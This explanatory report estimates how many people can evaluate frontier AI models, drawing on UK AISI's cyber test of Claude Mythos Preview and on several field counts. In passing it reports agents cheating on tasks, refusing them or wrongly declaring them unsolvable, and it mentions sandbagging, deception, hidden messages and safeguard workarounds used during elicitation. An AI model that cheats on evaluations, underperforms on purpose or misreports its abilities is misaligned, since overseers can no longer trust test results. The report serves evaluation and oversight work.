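# How many people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI systems

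## Who counts as qualified to evaluate a frontier AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means running structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The companies that build the models do this, as do a few government institutes and independent organisations. CalMatters described evaluators as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). There is no official count of evaluators.

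The number of qualified people matters mainly because there may be no time to train more. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A government in that position wants an assessment within days, so it has to find people who can already do the work.

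### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body created in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was among those that tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports its results. The test is a useful example because each stage calls for a different kind of person.

An evaluation begins with the choice of a risk. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its general approach is to concentrate on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and on areas where government knows things that others don't. Cyber offence fits both. The evaluators then work out how an ability they can measure, such as writing certain kinds of code, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. UK AISI calls this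 risk modelling, and it often requires highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. This work takes judgement about risk, backed by security knowledge.

Next someone has to build the tasks. UK AISI already had "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker chains dozens of steps together across many machines. So UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Building a simulation like this requires people who know how attackers compromise networks. It also requires skill in experiment design, such as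 dividing the attack into steps so that evaluators can measure how far a model got even if it fails. Biology tests need biologists at this stage too, because domain experts write the marking rubrics and human experts' scores are used to calibrate the automatic graders.

The next stage is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Evaluators reword the instructions, give the model extra training, work around its safeguards, or build software around it (a "scaffold") that lets it use tools and keep working through a long task. If they tune their set-up on the same tasks that they later score, the score will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In the Mythos test, the evaluators explicitly directed the model to attack, gave it network access, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and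 writes) per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and UK AISI expects that more tokens would have produced a better score. This stage is machine learning engineering, and it has no clear end point because nobody knows the limit of the model's ability.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Time is usually short at this stage, so UK AISI says it designs and reviews the experiment, and even drafts the report, before it gets access to the model.

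Evaluators read transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what came back, because a success rate alone can mislead. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) examined 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several tended to give up on hard tasks and declare them unsolvable. From the pass rate alone, all of this would have looked like inability.

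The opposite error is to credit a model that cheated. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the AI testing unit in the US Commerce Department (formerly the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI), uses AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. A person still has to decide what the tools should look for and check that they find it.

Last, somebody must judge what the score means. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. It also drew little from the model's failure on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary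 office-computing part. This caution was soon justified when UK AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three.

Sometimes an evaluation's result depends almost entirely on the evaluator's judgement. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a software task the model could handle, measured in human working time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. An official who received either number without this explanation would be badly informed.

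### Which skills people can learn quickly

Hardly anyone has all of these skills, so it seems more accurate to call a team qualified than a person. CAISI lists software engineers, research scientists, cybersecurity and biological security experts, and measurement scientists among its staff. Without a biologist, even a large team of good engineers cannot judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work.

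Running an existing test is probably the fastest part to learn. UK AISI gives away the software it uses to write tests, and *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* is its public step-by-step guide to its transcript tool. A competent software engineer could plausibly be useful within weeks. Experiment design takes longer to learn from scratch, but people trained in a quantitative science already know much of it.

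Expertise in biology or cybersecurity takes years to acquire, but a testing team can bring in a subject expert to judge whether a model's output is dangerous, and that expert needs only a short introduction to the model. It is harder to say how long it takes to learn elicitation, the skill of drawing out a model's full capabilities. People learn it by working with recent models, and that experience becomes outdated as new models arrive. Judgement about risk probably takes the longest to develop, because it depends on having seen many results and having been wrong about some.

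These are estimates, and nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to train an evaluator. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that too few people have the skills to staff the independent auditors needed for a strong regime, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many people realise.

### A typology of the wider field

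The most detailed attempt to classify the expertise is in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI on how the US government could bring in outside experts during a crisis. Its "Typology of AI Security Talent" has eight categories. The right-hand column below is based on the competencies the report lists under each.

| Category | Typical work | Evaluation or adjacent? |
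|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research & Safety Engineering | Methods for understanding and controlling models | Adjacent |
| Model Evaluation & Red-Teaming | Designing tests, measuring capabilities, attacking models to find weaknesses | Evaluation proper |
| Multi-Agent Interactions & Safety | Studying how several models behave together | Partly evaluation |
| Engineering & Hardware Implementation & Monitoring | Watching models in use, rolling them back or shutting them down | Adjacent |
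| Adversarial Defense | Removing hidden backdoors, securing model files | Adjacent |
| Application-Layer AI Security & Abuse Prevention | Making products resist misuse | Adjacent, with skills that also help in testing safeguards |
| Data Integrity & Forensics | Tracing contaminated training data | Adjacent |
| Systems Safety & Risk Governance | Checking security controls against standards, writing formal safety arguments | Adjacent |

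The report's main text lists these eight, but the table in its appendix has a separate ninth entry, "Security Engineering" (protecting data centres and model files), which is also adjacent.

A count of "AI security talent" based on this typology would therefore include many people who have never evaluated a model. It would also leave out some people essential to an evaluation, because the report treats biosecurity and other subject experts as colleagues of the AI security talent rather than as part of it. Still, Model Evaluation & Red-Teaming is the only category of talent that the report lists as required in all seven of the possible crises it describes, which range from a stolen model to a sleeper agent in the power grid.

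### Three pools

Published figures are easier to interpret when it is clear which group they refer to. The *broad pool* is everyone doing technical research on AI safety or security, whether or not they have tested a frontier model. The *core pool* is the people who have designed, run or interpreted evaluations of frontier models as a main part of their job. The *available pool* is the part of the core pool that a given government could put to work within days or weeks.

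A hypothetical researcher, Hanna, works at a university on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and experiments on small models she trains herself. She is in the broad pool, and any count of AI safety researchers should include her, but she is outside the core pool because she has never tested a frontier model. She might join the core pool after some months in the right job.

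Suppose Gareth, a British citizen, has spent three years testing unreleased models for an independent evaluator in London, the kind of job advertised in Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025). He is clearly in the core pool. But CAISI employs only US citizens, so he is not in the US government's available pool, though he could be in Britain's. Other obstacles, according to the Institute for Law & AI, include slow security clearances, conflict-of-interest rules and employers reluctant to lend their staff.

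Subject experts fit the scheme badly. A virologist who spends two weeks a year probing models for dangerous answers falls outside the core pool because this work is not a main part of her job, even though the biology evaluation may depend on her.

### Why counts of the same people differ

Two people who agree on who is in the pool can still report different totals if one uses a headcount and the other uses full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE equals one person working full time, so two people working half time count as two in a headcount but as one FTE. Budgets tend to use FTEs, as IFP does when costing the staff that the US centre would need.

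Headcount and full-time equivalents (FTEs) can differ widely for people on call. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps whose members could serve the government for up to 130 days a year. A year has about 260 weekdays, so 100 reservists who each served all 130 days would equal 50 FTEs. If each served only ten days, they would equal fewer than four. But all 100 might work in the same week, which is what matters in an emergency. Headcount is therefore the more useful measure of the available pool, as long as it is not taken as a year's supply of labour.

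Job titles are a poor guide for outsiders trying to identify evaluators. A search for the word "evaluator" would miss two posts advertised by CAISI, the US centre. In December 2025 it sought an AI research scientist to design evaluations, but *Apply on USAJobs* gave the official position title as "IT Specialist (AI)". For another team, it sought a "Member of Technical Staff" to develop new ways of evaluating AI, a title that AI companies also give to engineers who do no such work.

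Counting evaluators from team pages leads to other errors. Of CAISSI's six teams, the cyber and chemical-biological teams develop, run and interpret evaluations, while the partnerships team manages agreements and helps write guidelines. The core pool is therefore smaller than the full staff but larger than the one team with "assessment" in its name.

Paper authorship is the easiest thing to count, but it only captures people who publish. An academic who contributed one section to a paper on evaluation methods is included, and may be counted again on another institution's list. Someone who spends the year testing unreleased models may not be counted at all. The UK AI Security Institute says it restricts information about such tests to those who need it and gives each exercise a code name.

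## Counting AI safety researchers organisation by organisation

The most detailed public count of the broad pool is probably Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum that many AI safety researchers use. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

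The technical half of the count is the closer match to the broad pool. It covers work from abstract theories of agency to commercial security products, and most of the people in it probably don't test frontier models as their job. But the published count gives a figure for every organisation, so anyone can pick out the evaluators and check the sums.

### How McAleese arrived at 600

McAleese made a spreadsheet of the technical AI safety organisations he knew of, with help from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new researchers. For each organisation, he recorded the year it was founded and a guess at its current size. He told a reader who asked about the sizes that he looked at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people associated with them, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information". For AI companies, he relied on their research agendas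 and publications, and included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

That seems a reasonable way for one person to cover dozens of organisations, but the guesses have no error ranges and the total depends heavily on a few of them. The eight largest organisations (UK AISI, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research, Goodfire, MATS and the Stanford Center for AI Safety) account for 250 of the 604 FTEs. Of the 66 organisations in the table that are still active, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, so overlooking a three-person start-up would barely change the total.

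The entry for Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, shows how rough the estimates can be. A reader noticed that the organisation was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and wondered if one of the lines was for volunteers. McAleese replied that the duplicate was a mistake and that he would remove it. The table now lists Apart Research with 30 FTEs, the same as Google DeepMind.

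Each organisation has a single category. Adding up the active ones gives these totals ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots):

| Category | Active organisations | FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evals | 3 | 100 | UK AISI (50) |
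| LLM safety | 14 | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Thirteen smaller categories | 24 | 110 | David Krueger's research group (15) |
| Total | 66 | 604 | |

McAleese writes that LLM safety is one of the three largest categories by both number of organisations and FTEs, but in his table it ranks fourth by FTEs, behind evals.

### The evaluators in the table

The three organisations under "Evals" are UK AISI with 50 FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they have 100, about a sixth of the technical total. Of the figures in the count, this comes closest to an estimate of the core pool.

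The figure of 100 is too high in one respect, because it includes people at these organisations who do other research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field by topic, lists a UK AISI alignment team that works on mathematical guarantees and on getting AI systems to debate each other so that people can supervise them. These researchers may well be able to evaluate a model, but evaluation isn't their main job.

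The omissions are probably larger. Because each organisation gets only one category, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, OpenAI's 15 as LLM safety and Google DeepMind's 30 as miscellaneous. The 100 therefore exclude several teams listed in Arb Research's survey: a Frontier Red Team and an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, a Preparedness team at OpenAI, and a Google DeepMind group that handles evaluations and models of possible threats. McAleese's technical table also omits xAI, which has a model evaluation team according to the same survey.

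The single category also hides some independent evaluators. McAleese puts Transluce, a research organisation with 15 FTEs, under interpretability. According to Arb Research, Transluce's work for the year included investigating how truthful OpenAI's o3 model was before its release. Anyone who spends much of the year on such work belongs in the core pool.

The US centre is missing for a different reason, which is that McAleese lists its 10 FTEs under governance in his non-technical table. This looks like a misclassification, because the centre employs engineers and scientists who design tests and read transcripts. He split UK AISI between the two tables, with 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance, and could have done the same here. Moving all 10 of the US centre's FTEs to the technical table would raise the number of evaluators from 100 to 110. The European AI Office, with 50 FTEs in governance,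 may need a similar correction.

Nor does the count have a place for subject experts, since no category in the technical table covers biology or chemistry.

So the 100 is best read as a rough figure for the staff of three specialist testing organisations in September 2025. It is less reliable than the 604 because some of the errors in 66 guesses should cancel out, but this is much less likely with three guesses, one of which supplies half the total.

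### Totals that do not match

The post has some errors in its totals. McAleese's text reports 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations and 604 FTEs are active. The table lists 69 organisations, three of them closed. The FTEs in the table add up to 629, or 604 without the closed organisations, but the line at the foot of the table still gives 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, probably left over from before he corrected the duplicate. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489.

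These errors don't matter when the figures are rounded to 600 and 500, but they are a reason not to quote 604 as an exact count.

### The growth rate

McAleese also estimated that the number of technical FTEs was growing by 21% a year, a rate that can be used to update his figures. However, he had only each organisation's current size and needed a number for every year since 2010, so he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it is now. For example, he counted 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010 onwards. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals.

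A commenter named Daniel, who was around the field in 2015, said the graph's estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high. He remembered at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic risks from AI. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to his assumption that each organisation's size stayed constant. He suggested it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly, though that would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

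Making the early years too large makes growth look too slow. The size of the effect is easiest to see in 2022, because he made a separate count that year. Under the constant-size assumption, the organisations in his 2025 table had 386 technical FTEs in 2022. His count at the time was about 300. The annual growth rate over the next three years depends on which of these is the starting point:

- From 386 to 604, growth is (604 ÷ 386)^(1/3) − 1, or about 16% a year.
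- From 300 to 604, it is (604 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1, or about 26% a year.

The lower rate is an underestimate because it includes staff in the 2022 count whom organisations had not yet hired, while the higher one treats every organisation that McAleese overlooked in 2022 as new. A list drawn up in 2025 will also tend to miss groups that closed long before, which biases the growth rate upwards. McAleese's 21% is in the middle of the range between the two rates, and the evidence probably doesn't support anything more precise than somewhere between 15% and 25%.

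This method cannot show how fast the core pool of evaluators has grown. The table gives 2023 as the founding year of all three "Evals" organisations, and the method assumes that each organisation's size has stayed constant, so it counts no evaluators in 2022 and 100 in every year since.

The figures for non-technical work are even less reliable. McAleese fitted a straight line to them and called the result growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. At 30% a year, the 100 FTEs of 2022 would also have grown to only about 220 by 2025, but he found 500. Much of the difference must come from a longer list of organisations. Those that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the new table, and they seem unlikely to have all nearly tripled in size.

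### How well the earlier forecast did

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the 604 in his new count.

He made another projection in 2024, in reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*. Starting from 400 people in 2022 and assuming growth of 28% a year, he calculated that after a year and a half there would be 400 × 1.28^1.5, or about 580, in technical and non-technical work together. Another year and a half at the same rate would have brought the total to about 840 by September 2025, but he counted 1,100.

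McAleese calls the 604 the "true value", but it is a second estimate, made from a longer list of organisations. If he had used that list in 2022, his starting point would have been higher, and so would his forecast. The errors may be due as much to organisations he didn't know about as to hiring he didn't foresee, so they are not clear evidence that the field is growing faster than expected.

### Whether the count is too low

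McAleese had earlier estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new graph showed more than 100. His revisions of past years always went up, apparently because he kept finding people who had been doing this work for a long time. One commenter argued that if this pattern holds, he is probably missing many people now too. The commenter suggested that the undercount could be 50% to 100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

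McAleese called this a good observation but did not say whether he found the figure plausible. He gave two reasons for the revisions. The new list includes more organisations, which supports the commenter's point, but he had also changed how he estimated past staffing. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from one FTE. Under that assumption, Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs in 2025 would imply about 13 in 2016, whereas the new assumption gives 30. A good part of the increase in the 2016 estimate therefore comes from the changed assumption rather than from newly discovered people.

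The revision for 2022 is a somewhat fairer test, since the change of rule has had less time to distort it. The estimate rose from about 300 to 386, a little under 30%, and some of that increase reflects later hiring. This suggests that the organisations McAleese has overlooked would add perhaps a third to his total, and probably wouldn't double it.

But he may also have underestimated the organisations he did include. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table, and another was surprised at how few technical safety researchers McAleese had found there and at Anthropic. McAleese conceded that his figures could be too low because both companies had grown so quickly. He also pointed out that many employees may work on safety some of the time, and his method doesn't count them even though their hours could add up to a lot of FTEs.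 Company figures are hard for outsiders to estimate, though Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also arrived at a small number of people, who "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

This second kind of error matters more for the core pool, because a company's testing team consists almost entirely of evaluators, while an overlooked university group would add few, if any.

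### Why another estimate runs to several thousand

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has a much higher figure. Its undated page *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at nearly all mental work. The page also cites a 2025 total of 1,100, but suggests that this might be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on "AI safety".

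The criticism is only partly fair to McAleese's list, which includes several general AI companies and university research groups, though he tried to count only the safety researchers in them. 80,000 Hours doesn't show how it calculated its higher number, so readers can't check it or work out how many of the few thousand do technical work. But 80,000 Hours argues that too few people work on these risks, and a smaller number would have supported that argument better, so the estimate is probably sincere. Its order of magnitude may well be right.

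The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. McAleese estimated the amount of full-time work done at the safety organisations and teams he could identify, while 80,000 Hours estimated how many people focus on the risks, whoever employs them. The table below applies each definition to some typical cases. The last column involves guesswork because 80,000 Hours does not specify whom it includes.

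| Person | In the 100 under "Evals"? | In the 604 technical FTEs? | In the "few thousand"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester at METR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Engineer who designs tests at the US centre | No | No, in the non-technical 500 | Probably |
| Academic who studies interpretability | No | Only if the research group is on the list | Probably |
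| Campaigner for a pause in AI development | No | No, in the non-technical 500 | Probably |
| Engineer who protects an AI company's model files | No | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Virologist who tests models two weeks a year | No | No | Probably not |

The first three people could all help a government evaluate a new model next week, but only one of them is in the 100. The wider definition includes the other two, but also campaigners, policy researchers and many others who have never run a test. A government that took "several thousand" as its number of potential evaluators would be seriously mistaken.

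### Counting by topic instead

Arb Research avoided the problem of classifying organisations by classifying their work instead. Its review, published in December 2025, divides technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and gives a range of FTEs for most of them, so an evaluator at Anthropic can count as an evaluator whatever the rest of the company does.

Twelve of the agendas come under "Evals". They include tests for deception, the ability to act autonomously, knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. The estimates run from 1–10 FTEs for tests of whether models can hide messages in their output to "100+" each for capability evaluations and red-teaming. The lower ends of the twelve ranges add up to 361 FTEs.

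The sum of 361 is more than three times the core pool of 100 that McAleese's table suggests, but it isn't evidence for any particular number of evaluators. According to Arb's *Methodology* page, people and work can appear under more than one heading. METR and Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, are each named under three of the twelve agendas. If the overlap were total, the sum would shrink to the largest single entry, which is "100+". Many of the papers listed also come from academics, who may have tested only small or older models. The real number of evaluators could still be well above 100.

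Arb Research also acknowledges that it spent about two hours on each entry in the review, used only public information and left out most work on the misuse of AI. Leaving out that work matters for counting evaluators, because a cyberattack test like the one UK AISI ran on Claude Mythos Preview is largely about misuse.

Arb's figures also show how much one decision about scope can change a total. The review estimates the number of people who adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", most of them on company product teams. McAleese's rule of counting only dedicated safety teams would exclude most of them. Including them would nearly double his count of the technical field.

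Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21%, but doesn't show how it got this figure, so it may not be independent confirmation. Arb's review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb's explanation is that "we looked harder and the field has grown", which would explain the rise in McAleese's numbers equally well.

Nobody seems to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation count in 2026. If technical work has kept growing at between 16% and 26% a year, McAleese's 604 FTEs would have grown to about 730 to 810 by December 2026, before correcting for people he missed. This calculation would be meaningless for the 100 evaluators, because their number depends on what three organisations decided to do.

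## Academic researchers and people in training

McAleese's table includes some university research groups, but most academics who study AI safety work somewhere he didn't list. The usual way to find them is through their publications, which number in the tens of thousands and have thousands of authors, far more than his 604 technical FTEs.

### How a database finds safety papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. The leading research repositories have no category for AI safety, and *How we define AI safety* explains how ETO created one. Staff wrote a definition, used it to label articles by hand, and revised it several times. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to guess whether an article was about safety, and kept each rule that was right about at least 74% of the articles it picked out. ETO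 used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its collection.

ETO's definition is deliberately broad. It covers research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on bias, explainability and resistance to misleading inputs. A paper on whether a sticker can stop a self-driving car from recognising a road sign would probably qualify.

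On this definition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and notes that the classifier sometimes produces false positives. The newer tables in the Observatory's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. They list 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 55,000 to 58,000 articles overall.

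The same tables rank companies by number of articles. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, so the ranking is a poor guide to who can test a frontier model.

### From papers to people

ETO's tables don't count authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts 20,690 authors in a narrower collection of 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on keywords, 9,634 of them had written only about safety, but 87% of that group had just one paper in the collection.

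Much of the gap between the two counts arises because McAleese estimated how much full-time work was going on at one time, while an author count includes everyone who contributed over six years, even students who have since left and co-authors who ran a single experiment. If each of the 9,634 authors spent three months on safety research, that would be about 2,400 years of work, or 400 FTEs in an average year. The three months are a guess, but the work of thousands of authors could easily amount to hundreds of FTEs.

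McAleese's method also misses many people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It found links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be checked. The post estimates that its search overlooked about 10% of affiliations, so most of the other 804 papers probably came from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would leave out.

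### How few of the papers are evaluations

Two studies, the LessWrong post and *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used a language model to sort conference papers by topic from their titles and abstracts. *Whose Safety?* examines how often safety research deals with racism. Both studies centre their definition of safety on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, which makes it much narrower than ETO's. The table gives some of their counts.

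| Main topic of paper | Silva: ten conferences, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*: three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 2,182 | 2,328 |
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |

Papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as the kind of test UK AISI ran on Claude Mythos Preview, make up 0.5% of the safety papers in one count and 2.4% in the other. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since 999 of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count are from 2026. Both figures are probably too low, because both counts leave out preprints and workshop papers. Silva also leaves out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers would often send a new test.

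Academic papers that evaluate language models often don't test frontier models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) started with 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. For 12,668 of these papers, they could use a capability index from the research group Epoch AI to compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time. The model was behind the frontier in 10,341 papers, and there was no gap in 2,174 (17%).

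The 17% may be too low, because most papers don't say when their tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the typical gap was about a third as large, and at least a quarter had no gap. On the other hand, a doctor who puts exam questions to the latest chatbot counts as having tested the frontier, which is very different from what UK AISI does.

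Publication delays are a second sign of the same problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models, many of them medical. The newest model in each was typically 474 days old at publication, or 218 days in preprints. Peer review explains only part of this, since the models in journal articles were already about 300 days old at submission. These figures suggest that few academics are set up to assess a model in the weeks after its release, when a government would most want their help, though some who tested old models may have been able to test newer ones.

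Nobody seems to have published a count of authors who have tested recent frontier models, so this estimate is crude. The LessWrong count has 375 papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming or red-teaming. If 17% to 25% of them tested a frontier model, and each had five authors, that would be roughly 320 to 470 names, including some duplicates and some company employees. The percentages come from other fields, and counting preprints and benchmark papers could double or triple the result. The number of academics with this experience still seems more likely to be in the hundreds than in the thousands, and many of them will have tested a frontier model only once.

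### What academics can do without special access

Once a model is on sale, a university group can test it much as anyone else can. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built an agent on GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, and had it attack 15 real software flaws that were already public. It exploited 87% of them when given the published description of the flaw, and 7% without it. Testing it both ways was good experiment design, because the comparison indicates that the model was much better at using a known weakness than at finding one.

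But GPT-4 had been on the market for about a year by then. A government worried about an unreleased model needs the answer earlier, and academics can't provide it unless the company gives them access. Even specialist outsiders have limited access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not let evaluators into developers' live internal systems. Ordinary customers also have to work with the model's safeguards switched on. A university team without an agreement might well lose its account if it triggered the provider's policy-violation detector as often as one agent did in UK AISI's transcript study.

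Money also limits what academics can test. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts like those in UK AISI's Mythos Preview test, at up to 100 million tokens each, would cost up to $5,000 for one model on one task. Many university groups could afford this once, but fewer could repeat it across dozens of tasks each time a company releases a new model.

Cheap tests can badly understate what a model can do. In a worked example, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark would fall to about 10% after nine downgrades, which included switching to older models and taking away tools. Only three of the nine steps are based on direct measurements from that benchmark, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the score would surely fall. An academic with a small budget may report that "AI" cannot do a task that a better-funded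 team could get it to do.

Academics could still help in an emergency. They can design experiments, check whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and judge answers in their own subject. They can also use models with downloadable weights to practise the extra training and internal inspection that companies rarely allow on their best systems. With access and a computing budget, the more experienced groups could probably contribute within days. In the United States, however, the work may require a security clearance, which would exclude the many academics who aren't citizens.

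### How many newcomers there are

Most people who move into AI safety research now do so through fellowships, spending some months on a project under an experienced mentor. MATS is among the best known. In the LessWrong count, it is the lead organisation on 48 conference papers, more than any other, although that total includes some papers that mention the programme only in their acknowledgements.

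According to an April 2026 estimate, roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people across all programmes are likely to complete a research fellowship that year. This is more than three times McAleese's figure for the whole technical field in 2025. There is no shortage of applicants, since many programmes accept fewer than 3% of them.

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an AI safety organisation. The 80% figure can't be applied to everyone in training, because MATS is highly selective and well connected. Short or remote programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows, and there is little reliable information on what happens to fellows from most of them. The MATS figure may also include people who have since left the field, and it covers work on policy and interpretability as well as evaluation.

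The 80% figure seems too high for fellowships in general, because it would mean that 1,600 to 2,000 of this year's fellows find work in the field. If the technical workforce McAleese counted grows at 16% to 26% a year, it will add only about 100 to 200 FTEs annually. Some fellows will go to universities or to companies he didn't list, some will take policy jobs, and some will do a second fellowship and be counted twice, but these seem unlikely to account for more than a thousand people a year. Either many fellows leave the field, or it is now growing far faster than the 2025 data indicated.

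Hiring managers still report a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise others, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. Few people just out of a fellowship can work that independently. More fellowships for beginners would therefore add few people to the core pool unless there were also more mentors.

### How long it takes to train an evaluator

A machine learning engineer who has built software with language models for five years but has never evaluated one for dangerous capabilities could probably run UK AISI's existing tests within two or three weeks. After three to six months in an experienced team, the engineer might be able to build a new task, get good performance out of a model, and notice from the transcripts when something has gone wrong. Learning to lead an evaluation and explain the result to a minister would probably take a year or two, or less if the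 engineer already knew a field such as cybersecurity.

These are guesses, but the job market gives them some support. Fellowships typically last a few months, and employers still think most people who complete them need supervision. Someone with Marta's experience should learn faster than a recent graduate.

A government therefore can't usefully enlarge the core pool within weeks. It can move existing evaluators to the most urgent work and give them engineers to run standard tests and academics to check the designs. Even this requires doing the paperwork in advance, because the US government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

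A year is long enough to train people like Marta, and the main limit is likely the number of people who can teach them. If half of the roughly 100 evaluators in McAleese's table each trained one newcomer every six months, they would add 100 people in a year and double the pool, but they would get less of their own testing done in the meantime.

If those newcomers could teach others, and the pool kept doubling, it would reach 800 after three years. There are easily enough fellows and engineers to fill the places. It would be harder to pay for 700 new jobs and to keep people in them when AI companies offer higher salaries.

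## Evaluators inside the AI companies

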